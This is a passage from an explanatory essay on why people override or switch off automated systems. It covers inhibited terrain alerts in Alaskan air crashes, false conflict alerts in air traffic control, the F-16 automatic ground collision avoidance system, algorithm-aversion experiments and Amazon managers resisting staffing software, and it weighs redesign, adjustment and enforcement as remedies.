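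Physical variation can be hard to separate from missing information, because a machine that could measure every panel exactly might be able to correct for its position. The difference still matters when choosing what to test. A packing algorithm needs only one more number to detect that a roll of paper is too long. Boeing's robots would have needed to measure each panel and adjust their movements to it, inside and outside at once, while mechanics had done both by eye.

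Workers can also be wrong about why automation doesn't fit their work. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that warehouse managers repeatedly overrode staffing software and thought the work was too changeable for it. The problem would instead be missing information if the managers knew about changes that weren't in the software's data. Asking what had changed on the days they overrode it would show whether this was so.

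A poor fit between automation and the work also comes to light sooner when workers can easily refuse. Alibaba packers could reject an instruction in seconds, and their rejections provided enough data to train a model that predicted later ones. The 777 mechanics could not send a fuselage back, so the public learned of their disagreement through anonymous interviews. In the factory it showed up as overtime, which a strike at a supplier could just as easily have caused.

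## Aviation alerts that pilots and controllers ignored or switched off

Pilots can silence a terrain warning with one switch, and some air traffic controllers can silence collision warnings in a similar way. Whether they should depends partly on how many of the alerts are false, and most alerts about rare dangers are false even when the equipment works well.

### Why alerts about rare dangers are mostly false

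Suppose that 1 flight segment in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning that the aircraft will hit something unless the pilot acts. An alert sounds on 99% of the dangerous segments and on 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 segments, it sounds on 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 safe ones. So only 99 of the 10,089 alerts, or about 1%, are true.

This is Bayes' rule again, with an alert in place of an override:

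share of alerts that are true = 0.99 × 0.001 ÷ [0.99 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.999] ≈ 1%

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the alert caught every danger, only about 1% of its alerts would be true. For half of them to be true, designers would have to cut the share of safe segments on which the alert sounds from 10% to about 0.1%. That usually means waiting for stronger signs of danger before sounding the alert, which leaves the pilot less time to react.

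### When it makes sense to ignore an alert

Even a 1% chance of danger can be worth acting on. By the same break-even rule as for overrides, ignoring an alert is cheaper on average when

share of alerts that are true × cost of a miss < share that are false × cost of a needless response

In the example, there are about 101 false alerts for every true one, so ignoring them is rational only if a miss is less than about 101 times as bad as a needless response. A crash is far worse than 101 unnecessary climbs, so a pilot who knew nothing except that the alert had sounded should climb every time.

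Responding needlessly to an alert can be dangerous, though. Head (2023), in *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts*, describes the 2013 crash of an air ambulance helicopter. Investigators concluded that the pilot was probably responding to an obstacle alert when he climbed into cloud and lost control.

Pilots also usually have information besides the alert itself. Suppose that a clear view of safe ground ahead is 1,000 times as likely on a safe segment as on a dangerous one. A pilot who has that view can lower the odds that the alert is true from 1:101 to about 1:101,000, and it may then be reasonable to ignore it. But this reasoning applies only while the view is clear, so it does not justify switching off alerts that would sound later, in cloud.

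### Two crashes in Alaska

Many aircraft carry a terrain awareness and warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and alerts the pilot when the aircraft is too close to terrain. On 25 June 2015, a floatplane operated by Promech Air was returning eight cruise-ship passengers from a sightseeing flight near Ketchikan, Alaska, when it hit a mountain that cloud had probably hidden. The pilot and all eight passengers died. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the switch for the terrain alerts set to "inhibit".

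The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Promech Air, Inc., de Havilland DHC-3 N270PA, Ketchikan, Alaska* (2017) reports that several tour pilots said they inhibited terrain alerts because so many were nuisances. The equipment had to sound an alert whenever the aircraft cruised within 700 feet of the ground, even though the rules allowed it to cruise at 500 feet.

A second crash involved the same mismatch. On 2 October 2016, a Cessna operated by Hageland Aviation flew into a ridge near the village of Togiak, killing its two pilots and only passenger. According to the NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Hageland Aviation Services, Inc., dba Ravn Connect Flight 3153* (2018), the plane had spent most of the flight between 500 and 700 feet above the ground. That altitude was legal but low enough to set off the alerts.

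Investigators fed an estimated flight path into a simulation of the warning equipment. With the alerts on, the crew would have heard them continuously for most of the flight. They would have heard a new caution 46 seconds before the collision and an order to pull up 36 seconds before it, which would have left enough time to escape.

The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably inhibited the alerts for most or all of the flight. It inferred this from the simulation and from the routine use of the inhibit switch by Hageland's pilots, because the aircraft had no cockpit recorder and the impact had destroyed the relevant memory. Investigators found the switch in its normal position, although the crash could have moved it. If the alerts were on, nobody knows why the crew did not respond to them.

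A second Hageland crew took off two minutes later and at first followed much the same route, also with the alerts inhibited for part of the way. They saw fog ahead, turned towards lower ground and landed safely. Switching off the alerts left both crews relying on what they could see, but it did not make a crash inevitable.

The NTSB gave the switch different weight in the two accidents. For the Hageland crash, it named the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility as the main cause and the company's tolerance of routine inhibiting as a contributing factor. For the Promech crash, it blamed the pilot's decision to continue and a company culture that tacitly endorsed flying in hazardous weather. It did not include the switch in the probable cause of the Promech crash, but said in a separate finding that nuisance alerts, and the inhibiting they lead to, stop the equipment from protecting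 low-flying aircraft.

The pilots' refusal was good evidence of a design mismatch, because the equipment met its specification and no repair would have stopped it from sounding between 500 and 700 feet. But the refusal also left pilots without the full protection of the alerts when they later needed it. The NTSB points out that crews in these accidents hit the ground after visibility had deteriorated, not while they were choosing to fly low over ground they could see.

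### A switch that stayed where the pilot left it

The manufacturer's guide said the inhibit switch was for places such as small private airports that were missing from the equipment's database, and that pilots should not use it in normal operations. Hageland had no written policy on using the switch. Its managers told investigators that pilots could inhibit the alerts when they could see they were clear of the ground, but the company did not say when to turn them back on.

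Pilots had developed their own habits for restoring alerts they had inhibited. One restored them during the checks before landing, though her checklist did not mention them. She also advised other pilots to keep a hand by the switch until they had passed the terrain causing the alert. Another pilot restored the alerts after landing when he or she had inhibited them on the approach to an airport missing from the database.

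Once a pilot had pressed the switch, the alerts stayed off until somebody pressed it again. A white lamp was lit while they were off. Hageland's chief pilot called the lamp very difficult to ignore, but the NTSB argued that pilots who often use the switch may come to treat the lamp as one more nuisance and stop looking at it. One pilot thought she might once have boarded an aircraft and found the alerts already inhibited. The manufacturer recommended a test before every flight, which would have caught this, but Hageland required the test only before the first flight of the day.

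Hageland later added a step to its approach and landing checklist for turning the alerts back on. This step makes it less likely that one crew will leave the alerts off for the next. It is less certain to help with high ground on the way to the airport, such as the ridge, which was about ten nautical miles short of Togiak.

### Flying higher instead

Hageland could not change the 700-foot threshold, but it could also have removed the mismatch by setting a higher minimum altitude for its own flights. Earlier that morning, the accident crew had flown between the same two villages in the opposite direction at about 4,500 feet above sea level. Before the day's flights, a member of the company's operations staff had recommended flying under instrument rules, which require routes and altitudes that clear the terrain. The captain preferred visual rules, and the two agreed that the weather was good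 enough for visual flight.

The chief pilot defended the 500-foot minimum, saying that cloud often prevents visual flights from going higher and that hundreds of other operators used the same limit. Instrument flights were also hard to arrange in parts of Alaska with poor radio coverage and little weather reporting. The second crew's safety pilot said this route was much easier to fly visually because clearances could be slow to arrive.

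The refusal pointed to a real mismatch between the alert threshold and the altitude flown, but it didn't show which should change, because the threshold may have been too high for the work on some days and the aircraft may have been too low on others.

### What the regulator has done since

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the standards for this equipment. After the Promech crash, the NTSB asked it to reduce nuisance alerts for aircraft that often fly below the threshold while still protecting them. After the Hageland crash, the NTSB (2018) also asked the FAA to work with operators on procedures for testing, inhibiting and restoring the alerts, and to change the equipment standard so that inhibited alerts do not stay off indefinitely.

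The threshold is the problem the FAA has done most to address. Its standard for new models of the equipment, in force since August 2017, lowered the en-route threshold from 700 to 500 feet. This removes the formal contradiction, but an aircraft cruising at 500 feet over uneven ground could still set off alerts. The FAA also decided to let certain Alaskan operators use Class C equipment, which is meant for smaller aircraft. RTCA's *SC 231 May 2019 Summary* (2019), the minutes of a committee that develops the technical standards, gives the Class C threshold in cruising flight as 200 feet.

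A lower threshold should produce fewer nuisance alerts, but it also gives less warning, and pilots may still turn the alerts off. One of the earlier fatal accidents that the NTSB lists, near Juneau in July 2015, involved an aircraft whose alerts were off even though it had Class C equipment. RTCA describes use of the inhibit switch as a common theme in these accidents and in similar ones outside Alaska.

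The FAA's response on training was much weaker. In 2021 it told the NTSB that it was finalising a safety alert to guide operators on using the switch, but Head reports that the alert never appeared. In March 2023 the agency instead issued *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*, a notice of less than two pages in a series meant for less urgent information. It warns about distraction and complacency and advises operators to check that their training covers the switch. The notice is not binding and does not describe a good procedure.

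Head suggests this may be because nobody agrees on one. Designers first developed the equipment for instrument flights, where being close to the ground always means something has gone wrong. On a low visual flight, the pilot is close to the ground on purpose. An expert committee examined several ways to handle this and found limitations in all of them. By April 2023, the FAA was also researching collision avoidance for aircraft that fly low near terrain.

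Head's account of the FAA's response does not mention a change to the switch. If a timed switch restored inhibited alerts after five minutes, a crew on a 24-minute flight like Hageland's might have to press it five times, and might learn to do so without thinking. But each press would also give the crew a chance to notice that the view had changed.

### Controllers who still responded to true alerts

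The usual explanation for ignored alerts is the "cry wolf" effect, in which many false alerts lead people to respond late, or not at all, to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in real traffic. A conflict alert warns controllers that two aircraft are about to come closer than the required minimum distance.

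The researchers examined radar tracks from around the time of 497 alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. (The journal version of the study gives slightly different figures, with 495 alerts and 45% false.)

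Wickens and colleagues found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation, which suggests that false alerts had not made controllers complacent. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

This result is compatible with what happened in Alaska. When 47% of alerts are false, true alerts slightly outnumber false ones, so ignoring them would be rational only if missing a true alert did less harm than responding to a false one. Controllers could also follow the conflict themselves on a radar display, in any weather.

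The controllers' habit of acting early makes the result harder to interpret. A controller who has already dealt with a conflict does not need to trust the alert, so prompt action does not show that the alert caused it. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect. The study is better evidence that the false alerts did little harm in these conditions than that controllers relied on the alerts.

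### Alerts set off by an aircraft's own shadow

In a later study of upper airspace in West Africa, controllers judged 313 of 315 short-term conflict alerts (99.4%) to be false. These alerts are meant to be one of the last barriers against a collision. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, by Diack, Blundell and Li, covered every such alert that one system recorded between January and November 2023. Three controllers, two of them with more than 20 years' experience, checked the number of aircraft in each event and the distances between them.

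| Aircraft actually involved | Alerts | True alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 0 |
| One | 229 | 0 |
| Two | 57 | 2 |

The system received each aircraft's position from radar and from the aircraft's own broadcasts. When it failed to merge the two positions, it displayed one aircraft as two and calculated that they were about to collide. These errors caused 82% of the alerts.

Diack and colleagues attribute most of the other false alerts to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of active flights they had to manage. If so, this workaround for a heavy workload added to the workload by producing false alerts.

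The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said that false alerts increased their workload, and ten said that false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. When asked how they usually responded to an alert, 19 said they analysed it before acknowledging it, and seven (27%) said they simply inhibited the alerts because there were so many.

By the earlier formula, ignoring these alerts would be rational only if a miss were less than about 157 times as bad as a needless response. A needless response here is a look at the screen rather than a climb or a turn, so checking seems well worth the effort. The seven controllers might reply that they had better warnings, because the same system gave other accurate alerts that predicted conflicts earlier. There were no incidents during the study.

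That clean record does not show that inhibiting alerts was safe, because two true alerts in 11 months are too few to tell whether controllers would miss one. The remedy is clearer than in Alaska because these were false alarms rather than nuisance alerts, so engineers can get rid of most of them by merging the two position signals properly.

### The F-16 system that takes control

The US Air Force eventually stopped relying on warnings in fighter aircraft and automated the response. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) states that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues) cites a 2005–06 analysis which found that the rate of such accidents had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. Existing systems gave so many nuisance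 warnings that pilots turned them off, and no warning can help a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works in five steps:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the terrain nearby and compares the path with it.
4. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, at five times the force of gravity.
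5. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

Fighter pilots do not like to give up control, and according to the slides in *Distrust of Automation*, the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community". But this resistance can't account for the whole delay. According to Niedober and colleagues, development began in 1984, but for years the programme treated the system only as support for other tests. By 1996 the Air Force had no money left for it, and the team looked abroad for a partner and found one in Sweden. A major turning point came in 2003, when the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. The system entered service in 2014.

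### A limit of 1.5 seconds

The engineers ran flight tests to quantify the pilots' complaint about nuisance warnings. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers identify pull-ups that had come earlier or later than intended.

The results led to the rule that pilots would not regard an automatic pull-up as a nuisance if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground. The engineers called this interval the nuisance budget, and it also had to cover any errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted flight path.

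A warning alone could not satisfy the rule, because even a fully aware pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react reliably. A useful warning therefore has to come at least 2 seconds before the last moment, which is half a second too early. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning of this kind can be free of nuisance. Automating the pull-up removes the reaction time, so the system can wait until almost every pilot would agree that the aircraft has to climb.

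The designers also ranked their aims. The system should first do no harm, then not get in the pilot's way, and only then avoid collisions. Under this ranking, the system may fail to prevent some crashes if preventing them would mean interrupting pilots who are in no danger. Such failures appear to be rare, since tests indicated that the system would prevent about 98% of these collisions.

### What test pilots and operational pilots thought of it

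Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and they liked a display of two arrowheads that move toward each other as an automatic pull-up approaches. The pull-up resembled what they had learned in training. That resemblance alone might not have been enough to earn their trust, since air traffic controllers in an earlier study rejected a quarter of their own solutions.

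On a ten-level scale of automation, 65% of the test pilots whom Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the human. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, and 80% of them chose the same level. But the test pilots had extensive experience with the system and had helped to shape it, so their approval was weak evidence about pilots who would first use it in service.

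Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, report on a first year of interviews with operational F-16 pilots. These pilots also generally accepted the system, and news of the lives it had saved increased their trust. They kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware. They said that an automatic rescue did not damage a pilot's reputation.

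The new concern was that pilots would misuse the system. Ho and colleagues found that the display could change how pilots fly, and Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they could get. A pilot who flies lower because the system is there loses some of the safety it provides.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. This is a manufacturer's count, but it is consistent with the pilots' good opinion. We can't tell from the interviews how much the design changed their minds and how much the stories of rescues did, because the engineers had solved the nuisance problem before most pilots flew with the system, and the stories followed soon after. Pilots can still switch the system off, and a record of how often they do so, and on what kind of flight, would be stronger evidence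 than interviews.

### Refusing one alert or refusing them all

A person who dismisses alerts one at a time can still respond to the next one. Most of the West African controllers said they dismissed alerts individually, even though almost all were false, while Hageland's pilots routinely switched all their alerts off. The proportion of false alerts can't fully explain the difference. The West African system recorded only about one alert a day, which a controller could check on the screen, whereas the alerts on the Hageland flight would have continued for most of 24 minutes.

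The Alaskan equipment also had a single switch that silenced both the first caution and the urgent pull-up warning, in clear air and in cloud. A pilot who objected only to alerts between 500 and 700 feet in good visibility could not silence just those. Silencing every alert may therefore reflect the controls available more than the operator's opinion of each alert.

Pressing the switch is also weak evidence about any particular alert. A crew that presses it early in a flight would do so whether or not a mountain lay ahead in cloud, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. The Alaskan case was convincing because anyone could compare the 700-foot threshold with the 500-foot limit without asking a pilot's opinion.

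Switching alerts off entirely also leaves less evidence to study. Hospital prescribers override alerts one by one, so reviewers can later sort the sound overrides from the dangerous ones. Inhibited terrain alerts leave no such record, but an investigator could reconstruct one by repeating the NTSB's single-flight analysis for many flights, running recorded flight paths through a simulation of the equipment and matching the results with weather records. If nearly all the missing alerts would have sounded in clear air between 500 and 700 feet, a lower threshold should remove most of the reason for inhibiting them. If many would have sounded in cloud near rising ground, pilots would have been switching off warnings they needed, and a lower threshold would delay those warnings.

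## Choosing between redesign, persuasion and enforcement

Once an investigator has worked out why operators refuse a system, the employer has to decide what to change. A remedy for one cause usually does nothing for another. Training nurses to scan every barcode, for example, won't make a damaged barcode readable.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has the wrong goal or reacts at the wrong point | Change the goal or threshold | Lower the height at which terrain alerts sound |
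| Operators know a relevant fact that the system lacks | Supply the information | Fit a sensor that detects a grinding bearing |
| Operators are right to refuse one kind of case but not others | Limit the system to the cases it suits | Use riveting robots only on joints they can reach and align |
| Operators refuse sound outputs because they lack skill or have not seen the system's record | Train them and show them the record | Teach a nurse practitioner to start patients on a heart drug |
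| Operators dislike having no control, and small changes do little harm | Let them adjust the output | Let a forecaster move a prediction by a few points |
| A fair test shows that overrides make results worse | Enforce the system's use | Stop recruiters from hiring against a job test |
| The work goes better without the system, even after repairs | Withdraw it | Replace paired fuselage robots with flex tracks |

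When several of these findings are true at once, it makes sense to repair the system before trying to change the operators, because people who learn to accept faulty outputs stop correcting them. If operators can't do a task without a bypass, as in the guard assessment, enforcement is not an option.

Limiting where a system is used can keep benefits that withdrawing it would lose. In a hiring experiment, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) found that people often overrode an algorithm's recommendations on engineering candidates, and were right to. But people who received recommendations from an algorithm trained to predict outcomes got about 76% of their decisions right, compared with about 70% for people without recommendations. An employer with similar results might drop the recommendations for engineering candidates and keep the rest.

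If operators refuse to use a system because it takes extra time or loses them money, the employer has to change that. Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested advice on which products to stock in Japanese drinks machines. The workers had an incentive to increase sales but were reluctant to follow the advice. They mainly blamed the extra work, according to a summary from HKUST (2022), a university in Hong Kong. They became somewhat more willing when the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account, but paying them for the extra work would have dealt more directly with their complaint.

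### Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts

Some people will use an algorithm they would otherwise refuse if they can change its output, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) showed this in four experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In three of them, participants predicted how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and earned more for more accurate forecasts. Participants and a statistical model used the same nine facts about each student, and the researchers told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

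In the first experiment, 288 people each made 20 forecasts. One group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. The others had to choose between the model and their own judgement, under different rules:

| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing; they had to accept its forecasts unchanged | 32% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
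| Replace up to 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number | 73% |

The third experiment, with 816 people, tested tighter limits. Among those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. The share was 71% among those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. The differences between the three limits were small enough to be due to chance. People also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, on average by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

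People who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who had to use them unchanged or not at all. This was because more of them used the model, not because their adjustments improved the forecasts. Adjustments often made the forecasts worse, but a tight limit restricts the harm, since someone who can move a forecast by only 2 percentiles can't add more than 2 percentiles of error. Letting people replace whole forecasts was riskier. In the second experiment, on airline passengers, this option raised the model's use from 47% to 77% but left the group's average accuracy about the same.

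The fourth experiment tested whether people would still use the model after seeing it err. In a first round of ten forecasts, some of the 818 participants had to use the model unchanged, while others could adjust it. After learning how large the errors had been, only those who had used it unchanged became significantly less satisfied with their method. Everyone then chose a method for a second round. Among people who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it.

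In that second round, people who made limited adjustments had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as the 18.2 of those who used the model unchanged. The error was 20.3 for those who could adjust freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. More careful people may have chosen the better methods. But the researchers had randomly offered people either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better overall.

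None of the participants had information that the model lacked, so a tight limit on adjustments did them little harm. Skilled operators, however, may have information that the system lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Fildes and others on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced errors and their small ones were unnecessary. A tight limit would have blocked the useful adjustments and allowed the unnecessary ones. Limited adjustment is therefore a good remedy for algorithm aversion but a poor one for missing information. When the system lacks information, operators need to be able to make large changes and explain them.

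### When Amazon told managers to let the software fail

Amazon has tried both advice and something close to enforcement to set how many people work where in its warehouses. Managers used to decide this with spreadsheets and intuition. From about 2014, the company flew spreadsheet experts from its warehouses to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that the program was clumsy at first and recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

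In spring 2019, executives told managers at a large warehouse near Seattle to rely on AutoFlow, software that updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were mostly supposed to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He thought his team would have done better than the software.

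At first he was probably right. AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. It improved over time, and Amazon replaced the troubleshooters at individual warehouses with staff in Arizona who could monitor several buildings at once.

The episode is some evidence that faults operators have correctly noticed can disappear as a system improves. But Bloomberg Businessweek gives no figures for the improvement or for the cost of the early mistakes. It is also unclear how much the engineers learned from managers' restraint, and whether they could have learned as much from a record of the managers' objections.

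### Managers who evaded the newer tools

In 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon managers were resisting newer staffing software, citing internal documents and chat messages. One tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and identifies workers who could move to busier areas, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Internal documents put the possible savings at nearly 7 million hours of work and $193 million a year. Amazon called these figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

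IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's report, says that some managers ignored the recommendations and asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls. Amazon's documents described warehouses that assigned too many people, edited time records to hide hours and exploited loopholes in the system. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager demanded that it stop immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes.

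The managers gave several reasons, which call for different remedies. Some said the software cut staff after a brief dip in package volume, much as AutoFlow had overreacted in 2019. If so, engineers could make it wait longer before moving anyone. Others said it took people away from urgent areas, or that workers could not receive new tasks while systems synchronised. One said its staffing changes left packages circulating through the building instead of going through the first time. Amazon could check that claim in its tracking data.

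Another manager asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy man was much better at "chasing" than a small woman of 67, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). The software plausibly lacks information about differences between workers, but the way to supply it is to measure how they perform the task. Inferring it from age and build would be less accurate and might be unlawful.

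Some managers also wanted to keep extra people in their own areas to protect productivity there. Better software would not remove that motive. If Amazon judges a manager on one area, lending a worker to another can lower that area's productivity and brings the manager no credit. Judging managers partly on how the whole building performs would give them more reason to cooperate.

Amazon's planners concluded that advice was not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. One planning document said that "hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026". The company planned to limit how far managers could depart from recommendations.

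Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the story was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. It described the problems as neither widespread nor persistent, and said some of the quoted views came from an early planning document that did not describe the current system. The chat channel contained only a few managers and existed to collect criticism, which is a good reason not to treat its messages as a survey of Amazon's managers. This does less to rebut the reports of hidden hours, because those came from the company's own documents.

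### The case for enforcement

According to one of Amazon's documents, nobody could really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly true, because after an override it is often impossible to tell how the rejected recommendation would have turned out. An override can also make the rest of the plan look bad. If a manager refuses to send five people to packing, other recommendations that depended on their arrival may fail too. BGR reports that constant overrides seemed to prevent the system from working properly.

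But Amazon could measure some of the software's accuracy without enforcing anything. If the software predicts how many packages will arrive in the next hour, the company can compare the prediction with the actual number, wherever the workers are standing.

Enforcement may also persuade people whose experience of a system is too limited or unrepresentative. Cao, Hu and colleagues, in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, studied sales workers at an online education company who underused a matching algorithm and tried it mainly on unpromising leads. For three weeks, the researchers made some workers use the algorithm and others work without it. Being forced to use it raised later use by 15.8 percentage points. Cao and colleagues attribute the increase to less biased experience, since an algorithm tried only on poor leads tends to produce poor results.

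Poor results from overrides can also favour enforcement. Besides the recruiters who overrode a job test, *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where letting merchants override demand forecasts was harmful on average. But an average can hide useful overrides, so it supports enforcement best when nobody can find a group of cases in which the operators do well.

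### The case against enforcement

Enforcement removes the evidence that would reveal a fault. Amazon's earlier automation of office work shows that this can happen even without a ban. Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018) reports that employees who ordered stock could at first override the software easily. If a brand told them about a coming advertising campaign, they could use that information to order more than the algorithm expected to sell. Later they had to justify every override, and the push to automate made them reluctant to override the software.

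Elaine Kwon, who had been one of these employees, called the software "a better model", so discouraging overrides may have improved decisions on average. But the pressure against overrides applied to employees who knew about a campaign as well as to those with only a hunch.

Enforcement can also turn open overrides into hidden workarounds that corrupt the system's data. Suppose a station needs 12 people but the software allows nine. The manager keeps all 12 and edits the time records so that only nine appear. If the software learns from those records, it will recommend nine again, because the records show nine people doing the work. An open override would have shown the engineers that the manager thought nine was too few.

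If managers must accept the software's staffing plan but still answer for late packages, Amazon will be blaming them for decisions they could not change. That gives them a strong reason to find a workaround.

Employers can restrict overrides without banning them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a weekly planning system for more than 100 Amazon sorting centres. Staff can propose changes to 31 planning figures, such as attendance and the number of packages handled per hour. The system approves small changes automatically and sends large ones to a regional manager, who sees their projected effect. It records the old and new values, who made the change and why.

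This preserves much of the evidence, although staff who dislike asking for permission may propose changes just below the threshold. It also suits a weekly plan better than one that changes every three minutes, because a manager's approval would often come too late for the faster plan. AWS says the long-term aim is still to plan with minimal manual intervention.

### A trial that enforces at random

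Enforcing recommendations at randomly chosen times can show whether they work better than what managers would have done instead:

1. Before the trial, the employer and the managers agree on the results that matter, such as late packages, hours worked and injuries.
2. A random draw decides whether the software's recommendations are binding for each shift.
3. On every shift, managers record which recommendations they object to, why, and what they would do instead.
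4. On binding shifts, managers can still stop anything they believe is dangerous, without asking permission or risking punishment, and they record the reason afterwards.
5. The employer compares all the binding shifts with all the others, including those on which managers used the safety exception.

The analysis needs to include the shifts on which managers stopped the software, because they will tend to stop it on its worst shifts. Leaving those shifts out would make the software look better than it is. The same bias would arise if a product manager suspended enforcement whenever someone complained and the company then studied only the shifts when enforcement stayed on.

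Whole shifts or sites should be assigned at random, rather than individual workers, because moving a worker to one station leaves a gap at another. Assigning by shift allows more comparisons, but a backlog from one shift can spill over into the next. Assigning by site avoids most of that spillover, but a company with only a few sites could mistake an ordinary difference between buildings for an effect of the software.

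Either version needs a lot of data, because enforcement changes only the decisions that managers would have overridden. If they would override 20% of recommendations, and following the software in those cases saves five hours of work each time, the average saving is only one hour per recommendation. The recorded objections help by showing where to look for the difference. If binding shifts go worse mainly when managers object to cuts after brief dips, engineers know to repair how the software responds to those dips.

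The trial's result may not last. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, warns that people may rely on an algorithm differently outside a trial, for example because its false positives have become more common. An employer could guard against this by continuing the random draw on a small share of shifts. The trial is unsuitable where following a bad recommendation could do serious harm before anyone could stop it.

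### Why a target spoils the override rate

Amazon's documents listed fewer manual staffing interventions as a measure of success for 2026. Its offices had used a similar target. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by Alex Kantrowitz, reports that senior leaders set high goals for the share of retail employees' actions that software should handle entirely. Some manual interventions needed approval from the executive in charge of the product category.

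An override rate is informative because operators have reasons for their overrides. Once they are judged by it, they have a reason to accept outputs they believe are wrong.

The skilled worker in the earlier example overrides 70 of 100 faulty outputs and 45 of 900 sound ones, a rate of 11.5%. If the outputs are yes-or-no answers, 75 errors remain. If a manager sets a target of 5% and the worker reaches it by dropping overrides at random, about 30 correct overrides and 20 mistaken ones are left. Errors then rise to about 90, even though the override rate has more than halved.

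The worker could do better by dropping the overrides she is least sure of. But if each override needs a written justification, she may instead keep the ones that are easiest to explain. A sound from a bearing might be harder to document than the machine's age, even if the sound is better evidence.

A target for a low override rate is meaningless under full enforcement, because blocking overrides brings the rate to zero whether the software is good or bad. Requiring a minimum number of overrides to prove that operators are paying attention would be no better, since they could meet it by rejecting sound outputs. An employer can still track the override rate to find problems, as long as nobody's pay or appraisal depends on it. Targets can be set for late packages or injuries instead.

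### Whether the fault has gone or only the refusals

If operators override the automation less often after a change, the change may have fixed the fault, or operators may have given up or found a less visible way to refuse. The kinds of objection that remain can help distinguish these explanations. For example, if engineers make staffing software wait through short dips in volume, objections about short dips should fall while objections about urgent areas continue. If every kind of objection falls by about the same amount, pressure from managers is a more likely explanation.

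The original harm should also shrink. If managers objected because packages were circulating through the building, fewer should now circulate. An investigator can look for hidden refusals by comparing edited time records with door-badge data or a headcount on the floor. Changing some sites before others also helps distinguish the effect of the change from that of a quiet month, which would reduce overrides and late packages at every site.

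Engineers can run the new version on old cases that operators overrode and ask experts to judge both versions' outputs without knowing which is which. This tests whether the advice has improved, not just whether people accept it more often. The distinction matters for a system like the redesigned packing algorithm, which anticipates what workers will do even when the workers are wrong.

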